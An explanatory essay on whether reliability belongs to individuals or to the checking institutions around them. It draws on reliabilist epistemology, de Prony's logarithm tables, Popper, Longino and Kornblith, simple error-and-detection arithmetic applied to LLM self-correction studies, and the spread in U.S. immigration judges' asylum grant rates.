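# Is reliability a property of individuals or of the institutions that detect their errors?

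## What reliability is and three ways it can depend on others

Reliability, in the theory of knowledge, is the tendency of a person, an instrument or a procedure to give right answers. Researchers often measure it one judge at a time, as when a doctor reads a set of X-rays, a student sits an exam, or an AI model works through a fixed list of questions with known answers. But the answers people act on have usually been reviewed by others. A second doctor has looked at the X-ray, an appeal court has gone over the verdict, or referees have sent the paper back twice. Each of these is a check, meaning a step that can find an error in a judgement after someone has made it. Many checks belong to institutions, which are lasting arrangements of roles and rules for handling judgements, such as a court system, a journal or a screening programme. If the final answers are right 98 times in 100, the credit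 might belong to the people who gave them, to the arrangement that caught their mistakes, or to both.

Early modern philosophers mostly held that individuals should seek the truth for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts that René Descartes set out to find the truth by his own reasoning from his own clear ideas, and that the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, chose a motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it". In practice, inquiry was less solitary. Astola and Alfano (2024), in *Social Epistemology*, point out that Descartes consulted many people for feedback on the *Meditations*, in which he presents himself as thinking alone in his room. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people find the truth with the help of others, took shape only in the last few decades.

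### A share of right answers

Philosophers usually define reliability as a ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The share of true beliefs can be less than 1 but must be well above one half. Process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief, rests on this idea. The reliability of a person, model or procedure is therefore the share of right answers it gives over a stated class of questions under stated conditions.

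How reliable someone is depends on the class of cases and the conditions. A forecaster who announces "dry" every morning, in a place where it rains one day in fifty, is right 98% of the time, but he is never right on rainy days. A witness who recognises faces well at noon may do badly at dusk, and a belief based on today's weather forecast comes from a better process than the same kind of belief did twenty years ago. How finely to draw the class is an old difficulty for reliabilists, who call it the generality problem. Reliability can also be measured either by the answers someone has actually given or by those they would give across a range of possible cases. Someone who has called five coin tosses correctly has a perfect record, but their propensity to call a toss correctly is still one half.

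Engineers define reliability in a related way, as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet fit AI agents (language models that act through software tools), because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet, or what the limits of its operating conditions are. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep these separate from accuracy. Their use of the word differs from the philosophers', since an agent that fails every task in the same way is perfectly consistent even though its share of right answers is zero.

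Consistency means giving the same answer to the same case, on different occasions or by different judges. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. They score outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so this agent gets 0.04. An agent that wrongly refused all five times would get the maximum score of 1, so an agent can be consistent without being correct. Across 15 models, calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

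Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she gives. Someone can be well calibrated and still know very little. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined an agent whose opinions are true 70% of the time and who is 70% confident in each one. Her calibration is perfect, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of her opinions a second reader should check, because it is the same for the true ones and the false ones.

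"Safety" has two unrelated meanings here. Epistemologists call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. In their standard example, Henry drives through a district full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is usually reliable and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at the next building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between global reliability, over many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations close to the actual one. For engineers, safety concerns how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

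### Causal, constitutive and evidential dependence

People who say that reliability "depends on others" may mean any of three things.

People who say that reliability depends on others may mean that others formed the skill. A trainee radiologist reads a scan, learns a week later what the biopsy showed, and adjusts. After thousands of cases, she reads scans well. This is causal dependence. It works through feedback, which lets whoever made a judgement learn whether it was right. AI models can also acquire skills this way. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model using rewards based on known correct answers, and how the model learned to spend more time re-evaluating its first approach even though self-correction was not singled out as a goal. Causal dependence concerns only how a skill was acquired, so someone who has the skill may exercise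 it alone.

A stronger claim, called constitutive dependence, is that other people's work is part of the process that yields the answer. In Sanford Goldberg's argument for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, A sees something under conditions that leave her belief just short of justified, and tells B, who believes her. Nothing goes wrong in B's own thinking, and the belief may well be true. Goldberg holds that B's belief is unjustified and that the fault lies in A's eyesight, so the process that has to be reliable extends beyond B. Most philosophers of testimony still resist this and consider only the hearer's own evidence and faculties.

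A claim that several referees have vetted is likely to be more trustworthy than the same claim posted anonymously on a forum, as Astola and Alfano observe. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about coding assistants, where a programmer who reviews each suggestion serves as a "reliability backstop". An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with that review but unacceptable when it runs unattended. Neither example settles whether checks make whoever is being checked more reliable, since one can agree that the vetted claim deserves more trust and still deny that its author has become more reliable.

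The claim of evidential dependence is that only an outside standard can show how reliable someone is. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the match as a success for the gauge. After a month the gauge has a flawless record, but the record is no evidence that it is reliable, because no reading could have counted against it. She needed a check independent of the gauge, such as a dipstick. Judging experts raises the same problem. When two experts disagree, another expert is best placed to tell which one to trust, and a layperson has to rely on things like track records.

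The outside standard can itself be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test called τ-bench, in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose across the board, and their calibration improved most noticeably, because agents that had confidently given right answers no longer lost marks for them. Other people's work on the answer key improved these scores without any change to the agents.

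A person may accept one of these claims and reject another. A retired examiner who learned from thirty years of corrected cases and now marks alone owes her skill to others, but nobody else takes part in producing her verdicts. If a novice programmer's code goes through strict automated tests and he never sees the results, the tests are part of what makes the released code reliable, but they have taught him nothing. A gauge can be accurate even if nobody has ever compared it with a dipstick, so evidential dependence, the need for other people to confirm reliability, does not by itself show that reliability lies outside the individual.

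Evidential dependence also has a limit. If nobody could reasonably trust a source before another source had confirmed its reliability, that second source would need confirming too, and James Van Cleve has argued that theories of this kind lead to wide-ranging scepticism. A more modest version avoids this objection. Roxanne may be justified in reading the gauge without first testing it, but she cannot use its readings to test whether it is reliable.

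### One producer and one check

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a check can contribute. Let e be the error rate of a producer, the person or model that gives the first answer. Let d be the detection rate, the share of existing errors that the check finds, and let f be the rate of false corrections, the share of right answers that the check turns into wrong ones. If every error the check finds then gets put right,

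final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − d) covers the errors the check misses, and (1 − e)f covers the right answers it spoils. Suppose a producer gives 1,000 answers and errs on 10% of them, and a check catches 80% of the errors and spoils nothing. The check misses 20 of the 100 wrong answers, so the final error is 2%. If the check also spoils 2% of the 900 right answers, that adds 18 wrong answers, for a total of 38 and a final error of 3.8%. The false-correction rate is small compared with the 80% detection rate, but it nearly doubles the final error because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

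The check helps on balance only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule for chains of calls to language models and shows how quickly it becomes stricter as the producer improves. If the producer is right 75% of the time, the share of errors the check fixes must be more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times as large, so a check that spoils more than one right answer in nineteen does harm even if it fixes every error.

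Measured rates fall well within the range where this matters. In *AMTFV* (2026), a language model used tools to verify its own mathematical answers, which turned 18.4% of wrong answers into right ones and 2.8% of right answers into wrong ones. By the formula, those rates would help any producer who is right less than about 87% of the time and hurt any who is right more often, provided the rates stayed the same, which they might well not. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked from its own draft, and 100 when it also had material from a second model. He concludes that such rates describe a whole set-up (the task, the instruction, the information supplied and the scoring rule) and are not fixed properties of a model.

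Repeating the check makes false corrections matter more. With f = 0, the error rate after t rounds is e(1 − d)^t, a special case that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives and tests. An error rate of 10% falls to 2%, then to 0.4%, then to 0.08%. With f = 2%, it falls to 3.8%, then to 2.7%, and settles at f/(d + f), about 2.4%. This limit doesn't depend on the producer's initial error rate, so given enough rounds at constant rates, a good producer and a bad one end up with the same error rate, determined by the check alone. Constant rates are a generous assumption, since an error that a check misses once may be the kind it will miss again. With real models, errors can even increase. When models judged their own answers over several rounds in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), they mostly broke more right answers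 than they fixed wrong ones.

### When the worse producer gives the better answers

Take two producers, one careful, who errs 5% of the time, and one careless, who errs 20% of the time. Take two checks that spoil nothing, a weak one that catches half of all errors and a strong one that catches 95%. The final error rates are:

| | Weak check (d = 50%) | Strong check (d = 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful producer (e = 5%) | 2.5% | 0.25% |
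| Careless producer (e = 20%) | 10% | 1% |

If the careful producer works behind the weak check and the careless one behind the strong check, their ranking reverses. The careless producer's answers are then wrong 1% of the time and the careful producer's 2.5%, so someone who has to rely on one of the two should take the careless producer's answers.

The reversal comes from the difference between the checks. When both producers face the same check, the careful one comes out ahead in either column, and in general this order holds as long as d and f add up to less than 1. But the same check may not have the same detection rate for both producers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models that checked answers caught a smaller share of the wrong ones when a stronger model had produced them, perhaps because better producers make subtler mistakes. If the strong check caught 95%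 of the careless producer's errors and fewer than 80% of the careful one's, the careless producer would come out ahead even though both faced the same check.

Reitich measured a related reversal on 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Meta's small model Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right and a model from the French company Mistral got 34.6%. When each solved the problems again after being shown the other's worked solution, Llama fell to 67.4% and Mistral rose to 85.2%. This was not a plain check, and Mistral may largely have been adopting Llama's answers, since it scored barely higher than Llama had alone. Still, anyone who saw only the second set of scores would misjudge which model does better alone.

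A check can help a weak producer only up to a limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass, and more attempts do not make a passing program more likely to be right. A weak model therefore could not match the single-try accuracy of a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it made. Better checking can raise that limit. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), smaller models matched larger ones when the researchers combined the scores of many imperfect verifiers.

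Tested alone, the careful producer, who errs 5% of the time, is more reliable than the careless one, who errs 20% of the time. But suppose neither ever works alone, and that after checking, his answers are right 97.5% of the time and hers 99%. We could count the check as one of the conditions they work under, like good light for a witness, which would make the careless producer the more reliable. Or we could count it as part of what produces the answer. The 99% would then belong to the producer and the check together, and her own figure would still be 80%. The definition of reliability permits both readings because it requires someone to state the conditions but doesn't limit what can count as one.

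## The philosophical case for the person and for the community

The careless producer counts as 80% or 99% reliable depending on where we take the process behind her answers to end. In process reliabilism, the best-known theory of reliable belief, it ends at the boundary of the individual. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He arrived at this view by comparing wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, with seeing, remembering and careful reasoning, which mostly lead to truth. Someone who glimpses a mountain goat far away has less justification for her belief than someone who gets a good look at one thirty yards off, and beliefs based on distant glimpses are also wrong more often.

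### The process inside one person

Goldman defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. A belief's causes usually include things outside the believer, such as books, instruments and other people, so he had to decide how many of these causes to count as part of the process. He included only events in the believer's nervous system, "though with some hesitation". He reasoned that justification depends on how well someone uses her own mental equipment to deal with the information that reaches her. On this view, a second doctor who catches a radiologist's mistake may improve the report that goes to the patient, but he is not part of the process that produced the radiologist's belief.

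Goldman does include the believer's past in his account of justification. Someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had may still be justified, because memory preserves the standing of the original belief. It also preserves that belief's faults. Nobody can expect memory to turn a false belief into a true one, so Goldman requires only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. He treats reasoning the same way, so a flawless deduction from an unjustified premise yields an unjustified conclusion.

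Virtue epistemologists treat reliability as a property of the knower. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes virtue reliabilism as concerned with how well an agent's intellectual traits or performances lead to truth. Ernest Sosa compares the believer to an archer. A skilful shot may hit the target only because one gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back, in which case the hit owes little to skill. Sosa calls a belief apt when it is true because of the believer's competence. He ties each competence to a field of questions and to suitable conditions, so good eyesight means correctly judging the shapes and colours of nearby objects in decent light.

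John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, holds that people who know something deserve credit for getting it right through their own ability. Jennifer Lackey objected with the example of a visitor who steps off a train in Chicago and asks the first passer-by for directions. He learns the way, but most of the credit seems to belong to the passer-by. Greco answers that a footballer who taps a teammate's brilliant pass into an open goal has still scored, even though the teammate did the harder part. If credit can be shared in this way, a virtue epistemologist can admit that other people contributed a great deal to a right answer, as long as the knower contributed some ability too.

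### One belief, many processes

To measure the reliability of a process or an ability, we have to describe it, and the way a person forms a belief always fits many descriptions. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that a maple stands near the house. She has used her eyesight, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the windowpane is solid. People who judge maples by their leaves are usually right, while people who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong, yet Smith did both in a single act. As Goldman had noticed, if we narrow the description until it fits only this case, the success rate is either 100% or zero.

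According to Conee and Feldman, a solution must follow a general principle, because anyone can pick a convenient description case by case. It must also give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and it must base them on reliability. A theorist who recognised only two processes, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would get sensible verdicts, but they would depend on whether the evidence was adequate, not on whether the process was reliable. Everyday categories are too broad. For example, a quick glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Classifying processes by habit also fails, since a reader who always judges an article's theme by its last paragraph will sometimes be justified and sometimes not. After considering scientific categories and appeals to context as well, Conee and Feldman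 call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Checks raise the same problem. When a colleague rereads a radiologist's scans, the radiologist's work fits both "reading a scan" and "taking the first turn in a two-reader procedure". Goldman's boundary would settle the matter by a general rule, as Conee and Feldman require. But the rule would awkwardly count her memory of last month's scan as part of her process and exclude her written note of it, even if the note were more accurate.

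The difficulty is milder for someone who only has to decide what to rely on. A clinic that wants to hire her to work alone needs her own success rate, and a patient holding the final report needs the rate for the two readings together. The difficulty remains for process reliabilism as a theory of justification, because the theory has to give a single verdict on a single belief.

Goldberg argues that a hearer's belief can be unjustified because of a flaw in the speaker's eyesight. This is in effect a proposal about where the process that forms the hearer's belief begins, and he supports it by comparing testimony to memory. Testimony carries a belief from one person to another, as memory carries a belief from one time to another. If a remembered belief inherits the faults of the original, Goldberg argues, then a belief taken from a speaker should inherit the speaker's faults. An individualist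 can answer that the person who remembers was responsible for forming the original belief and the hearer was not. But Goldman's theory judges a process only by how often it leads to truth, regardless of responsibility, and the speaker's eyesight affects the reliability of the hearer's belief as much as that of the speaker's.

Small children believe most of what they hear and are poor at spotting liars, yet they learn a great deal, partly because adults screen and correct what reaches them. Goldberg concluded that the process behind a child's belief includes this adult monitoring, a result he found counterintuitive. Shieber argues in *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* that this does not go far enough, because the adults are still individuals who judge other individuals one at a time. He writes that nearly every theory of testimony requires the hearer, or someone acting for the hearer, to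 be good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones. He bases his case against that requirement on a set of mathematical tables.

### De Prony's tables

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised almost 100 people to compute eighteen volumes of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the French government. Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating machines, described the project in 1832 as an example of the division of mental labour. He reported an estimate that the use of faulty tables to price annuities had cost the British government between two and three million pounds.

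De Prony divided his staff into three sections. The first, a group of mathematicians, chose the formula for each function that many people could most easily work through at the same time using simple arithmetic. The second, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers and passed these on. The third, sixty to eighty people, filled in the tables by adding and subtracting. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic. The finished sheets went back to the second section, which could verify them without repeating the calculations or even examining all of them.

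The method of differences, which underlies such tables, shows how this is possible. In the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the gaps between neighbours are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. A worker who receives the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can extend the list indefinitely by adding, without knowing what a square is. Logarithms follow no such simple rule, but over a short stretch a formula of this kind, with more columns of differences to add, approximates them very closely.

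Suppose the worker has to get from the square of 1 to the square of 11. At the third gap he adds 5 and 2 and writes 8. Every later gap is then 1 too large, the error grows from line to line, and he ends at 129 instead of 121. A supervisor who has worked out 11 × 11 separately only has to check the last number. If it is right, the additions before it are almost certainly right, since slips would escape notice only if they cancelled exactly. The comparison won't reveal a later slip in copying out the sheet, or a wrong formula if the supervisor used the same formula for the final value.

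With a check like this, the workers can make many slips without spoiling the tables, though the slips still make more work. Suppose that a run takes 100 additions and that the check catches every faulty run. A worker who slips once in 500 additions will spoil about 18% of his runs and have to redo them. One who slips once in 50 will spoil about 87%, so he will need between seven and eight attempts on average to produce a correct run. Both workers end up with correct tables, but the second does about six times as much work.

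Shieber says de Prony achieved a "non-locality of expertise", meaning that the ability to produce accurate logarithms belonged to the organisation and to no single participant. The members of the third section could not have chosen the formulas, and many would not have understood what the tables were for. The mathematicians who chose the formulas did little or none of the numerical work. Edwin Hutchins, whom Shieber quotes, explains how novices can contribute to such a system. If someone has arranged the task well, novices take the correct step in the computation by doing what colleagues expect with the tools at hand. Karin Knorr Cetina found something similar at the physics laboratory CERN, where newcomers could run data collection once others had removed the main bugs, installed safeguards and automated parts of the work.

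If expertise can be non-local, a hearer learns little by assessing the speaker. The CERN newcomer may know hardly any physics and still report the data correctly. The hearer can't easily assess the organisation either, because what makes it reliable is often hidden even from its members, who attend to their own tasks. Procedures change gradually, and the people who knew the reasons for a change leave. One could still trust an organisation for its track record without understanding how it works, but Shieber doubts that many people look at track records. He therefore keeps the reliabilist theory of knowledge and still treats individuals as the ones who know things, but he allows the process behind a belief to include instruments and other people's actions.

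He starts by assuming that most of what people learn from such organisations is warranted, since otherwise they would know very little. That is reasonable for mathematical tables, but an organisation that produces errors can be just as opaque. The annuity tables were opaque too, and according to Babbage many people knew the sales were losing money long before the government found out. Shieber's change to the theory allows for reliability that lies in an organisation, but it doesn't help people tell which organisations are reliable.

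### What the individuals still contribute

Babbage reported that the workers in the third section who knew only addition and subtraction were usually more accurate than those who knew more mathematics, which supports the individualist. These workers were individually reliable, though on a narrower class of questions, such as adding two numbers rather than finding a logarithm. But Babbage gives neither their error rate nor the share of their errors that the second section caught, and without those figures nobody can divide the credit between the two sections.

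An individualist can also point out that checkers are people, and a check works only if they are good at finding errors. A supervisor who gets 11 × 11 wrong, or fails to notice that 129 is not 121, will miss the error. Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, considers a similar objection to group reasoning, that a group succeeds only because at least one member has already reasoned well alone. He replies that groups sometimes reach a right answer when each member had only part of it.

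The tables suggest another reply. If the supervisor has only the worker's column of numbers, he has to redo the additions to find the slip. If he also has a separately calculated end value, he can find the faulty run at a glance. His eyesight and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the difference in what he detects comes from the arrangement. Detecting errors requires a competent checker, but the detection rate also depends on how the checking is arranged.

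The individualist can also reply, drawing on Sosa's conditions, that abilities often need the right surroundings. A good driver may crash on an icy road, but we don't conclude that her skill was a property of dry roads. Similarly, a scholar might be reliable only in a university with good libraries and demanding colleagues and still have an ability of her own.

This reply works for some kinds of help and not for others. Good light helps a witness before she answers, and knowing that a tough referee will read the paper helps an author in the same way if it makes her work more carefully. Both kinds of help improve the person's own first answers, and a test of those answers would show it. A referee who finds a mistake in a finished draft does not improve the first answer. If the author only deletes the sentence he marked, the correction is largely his. But if he remarks that something is wrong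 on page four and she reworks the proof, she has used an ability of her own, though she would not have used it without him.

### Correction by criticism

The mathematicians in de Prony's workshop knew what a right answer would look like, but scientists and citizens often don't, and they depend on criticism from one another. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people can correct their mistakes by discussion and experience, but not by experience alone, because they need discussion to learn how to interpret it. He thought human judgement deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are at hand. Mill still allowed that some people's judgement deserves more confidence than others', and he attributed the difference to their habits. He trusted the person who had listened to whatever others could say against him and learned from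 whatever was fair.

Karl Popper gave the individual a smaller role. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, he argues that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from each scientist's attempts to be objective. A scientist may be utterly convinced of a theory, but her conviction will only provoke her competitors to attack it. They settle the dispute by public experience, meaning observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

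Popper illustrated the point with a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories and observatories on his island. Crusoe works alone for as long as he needs and arrives at the same theories as scientists elsewhere. Popper denied that this would be science in the full sense, because nobody but Crusoe has checked the results or corrected the prejudices of his particular history. Crusoe has also never had to explain his work to someone who had not done it.

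Popper's Crusoe example does not show that a lone scientist is unreliable. Popper stipulates that Crusoe's theories match those of other scientists, so if theirs are right, his are too, even though he lacks objectivity in Popper's sense. Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a similar case. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, and one day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour says this belief is not justified, and many readers agree, but he stipulates that the power is reliable. If public criticism is part of what "objective" or "justified" means, Crusoe and Norman fall short by definition, but that does not affect how often they are right.

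"Objective" also has several meanings that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes objectivity as faithfulness to the facts, as freedom from personal bias, and as a feature of scientific communities. A claim can survive a community's criticism without being faithful to the facts, for instance if everyone who repeated the experiment used the same faulty instrument. Harry Collins described a related difficulty in the disputed attempts of the 1970s to detect gravitational waves. To know whether a result was right, physicists had to know whether the detector worked, and to know whether it worked, they had to know whether its results were right. Collins held that career and community interests helped break the circle. Allan Franklin replied that physicists can break it with good reasons, by calibrating the apparatus and ruling out sources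 of error.

Popper's reasoning about his example includes a claim about reliability. He thought that a solitary inquirer who reached the right theories would have done so almost by accident. A thousand Crusoes on a thousand islands would each have different prejudices and nobody to point them out. If most of them reached wrong theories, the one who succeeded would be lucky, like someone who correctly calls five coin tosses. Popper may well be right, but this is a prediction about how many of their own errors people can find, and a thought experiment can't confirm it.

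In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino lists four conditions for good criticism. A community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. They need shared public standards to which critics can appeal. And they must treat one another as intellectual equals to the extent that they judge an objection by its merit rather than by the rank of the person who raises it.

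Each of these conditions addresses a different way an error can survive. Without a journal or a meeting, someone who notices a mistake has nowhere to report it. Without shared standards, she can't get others to agree that it is a mistake, and if rank decides, a junior colleague's objection is ignored. The arithmetic of checks was based on the assumption that someone corrects each error the check finds, and the requirement that people respond satisfies that assumption.

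Longino wants many critics because evidence alone does not select a theory. Jones's fingerprints on a knife fit the theory that he is the murderer, but also the theory that he used the knife in the kitchen. Investigators bridge such gaps with background assumptions, which they may not notice if everyone around them shares them. In *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* (2021), she therefore treats disagreement as a resource, whereas most epistemologists treat it as a problem for the person being challenged. On her account, knowledge is a status that a community partly confers through critical exchange, and an individual has it by taking part in such a community. She finds even Goldberg's later work too centred on the individual. He lets justification depend on what a person's community may reasonably expect of her, but Longino asks how those expectations came to be reasonable.

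Her account is hard to convert into a proportion of right answers. The kind of success she means, which she calls conformation, includes truth and looser kinds of fit, and a community's standards may vary with its goals. But her conditions yield testable predictions. Other things being equal, a field where people answer their critics should leave fewer errors uncorrected than one where they ignore them.

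### Can people criticise themselves?

Popper's prediction about Crusoe and Mill's case for discussion would both be much weaker if people could find their own mistakes by careful thought. Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that they mostly can't. One of the two arguments Ambardekar identifies in Kornblith's case is that people do not know why they believe what they believe. In a 1977 experiment, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left-hand end, then explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Kornblith argues that people who are wrong about their reasons cannot usefully examine them.

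Ambardekar answers that she needn't examine them. He imagines a detective who suspects the butler for reasons the detective couldn't correctly identify. Before filing his report, the detective goes through the evidence again and sees that it points to the businessman, who planted clues against the butler. He has corrected his belief without learning how he formed it. The example shows that such corrections can happen, though not how often they do.

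Kornblith also argues that reflection rarely catches errors. People remember the evidence for their views better than the evidence against them, and they accept welcome evidence more readily than unwelcome evidence. When they reconsider a belief, they therefore tend to approve it. Kornblith calls the exercise little more than self-congratulation. If so, reflection would be a check with a low detection rate, and it would also do harm by making people more confident but no more accurate.

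For the sake of argument, Ambardekar accepts all this about people who reflect alone, but he denies that it applies to people who reflect together. Other people are more likely to disagree with a belief than the person who holds it, and she finds the objections they voice harder to dismiss than her own. People are also better at finding faults in arguments they think are someone else's. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tricked participants into thinking their own earlier arguments were another person's. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject the invalid ones.

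That result partly supports both sides. The participants found the flaws through their own reasoning, so the ability was theirs. But they had not used it while they thought the argument was their own, and in ordinary life the arguments people are willing to attack have to come from someone else.

Ambardekar claims only that social reflection does better than solitary reflection under favourable conditions, such as a diversity of views. He grants that like-minded groups can drive their members to extremes and that very deep disagreements can harden members' views. He also notes that philosophers hold seminars and conferences and referee one another's papers much as scientists do, yet agree on far fewer answers to their large questions. This is awkward for anyone who thinks criticism alone makes a field reliable. Ambardekar attributes the difference to the subject, where progress is hard to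 measure, rather than to the quality of the discussion. If he is right, the same kind of criticism removes many errors in one field and few in another, and critics need something besides one another to tell who has made the mistake. Popper thought repeatable experiments served this purpose, while Mill appealed to experience.

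## Judges and experts working alone, and what feedback does for them

In the United States, a single immigration judge decides whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Nobody has a set of correct answers to check these decisions against. The records can still reveal errors, because the judges in a courthouse draw their cases from the same pool.

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. They compared judges on the same court who had each decided at least 50 claims from people of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The court as a whole granted 30%.

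More recent gaps are just as wide. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonpartisan project that publishes court records, covers the six years to August 2025. In San Francisco, the strictest judge granted 4.8% of claims and the most generous granted 97.1%. In New York City, the range was 2.6% to 92.4%. These figures mix applicants of all nationalities, so the Miami comparison better isolates differences between judges.

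### What a gap between two judges proves

Suppose that each case has one right answer and that chance decides which judge gets it. Over many cases, both judges then face the same share of claims that deserve asylum. Call that share p. A judge's grant rate g can differ from p only through mistakes, since each wrong grant raises it and each wrong refusal lowers it. The judge's error rate e is therefore at least the distance between g and p, and for two judges

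e₁ + e₂ ≥ |g₁ − p| + |g₂ − p| ≥ |g₁ − g₂|

The two error rates must add up to at least the gap. In Miami the gap is 83 points, so the two judges were wrong in at least 41.5% of their Colombian cases on average. Someone who tossed a coin would be wrong in 50%. The same calculation for one nationality in each of the four largest courts gives:

| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Minimum average error of the two judges |
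|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 88% | 41.5% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 96% | 45.5% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 84% | 40.5% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |

The calculation doesn't show which judge made the mistakes. If only 5% of the Colombians deserved asylum, the strict Miami judge may have been right every time and the generous one wrong in at least 83% of cases. If 88% deserved it, the reverse holds. If the court's own rate of 30% was correct, the strict judge erred in at least 25% of cases and the generous one in at least 58%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly warn that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one in a court where the other judges refuse too many claims.

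Closing the gap in grant rates wouldn't prove that the errors had gone. If 30 applicants in 100 deserve asylum and a judge grants it to 30 others, her grant rate is correct, but she has decided 60 of the 100 cases wrongly.

The two Miami judges also came from the ends of the range, so their average error can't be applied to the whole court. Of the court's 22 judges with enough cases to count, six granted fewer than 15% of Colombian claims and five granted more than 45%. Any of these strict judges differs from any of the generous ones by more than 30 points. Five such pairs account for more than 150 points of error, or nearly 7% per judge across all 22. This is also a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher, but the records alone don't prove more than a modest error rate for the court.

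Ramji-Nogales and colleagues often count outliers, meaning people whose grant rates are more than 50% above or below the local average. This measure can mislead because a smaller difference in grant rates makes someone an outlier where the average is low. Asylum officers hear many claims before they reach a judge, and in Chinese cases about 60% of the officers in one office, Region H, were outliers, compared with about 7% in Region C. But Region H granted 15% of these claims on average, so an officer there who granted 23% counted as an outlier. Region C granted 72% on average, so an officer there could not be an outlier on the generous side, because that would require a grant rate above 108%. Region H was still very inconsistent, with grant rates from zero to 68%, and one officer refused all 273 of his Chinese applicants.

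### Chance, caseloads and discretion

The bound of 41.5% depends on random assignment. Court administrators told Ramji-Nogales and colleagues that they spread cases evenly without regard to merit. Some judges specialised in certain cases, such as those of unaccompanied children, but these cases made up only a few per cent of the total. Specialised dockets have since become more common, according to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), and a judge with one will see a different mix of claims from her colleagues.

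If cases are not assigned perfectly at random, the minimum error rate is lower. For example, if the share of deserving applicants differs by 10 points between two judges, errors have to explain 10 points less of the gap. The Miami judges would still have erred in at least 36.5% of cases on average. Differences in caseload could explain the whole gap only if the share of deserving applicants were 83 points higher for one judge than for the other.

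GAO, Congress's audit office, tried to remove such differences statistically in *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), which covered more than 198,000 cases and controlled for nationality, legal representation, the date of the decision and several other factors. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were still at least four times more likely to win before the most generous judge than before the strictest. GAO had no data on the merits of the claims, so only random assignment of cases can rule out that some judges received stronger ones.

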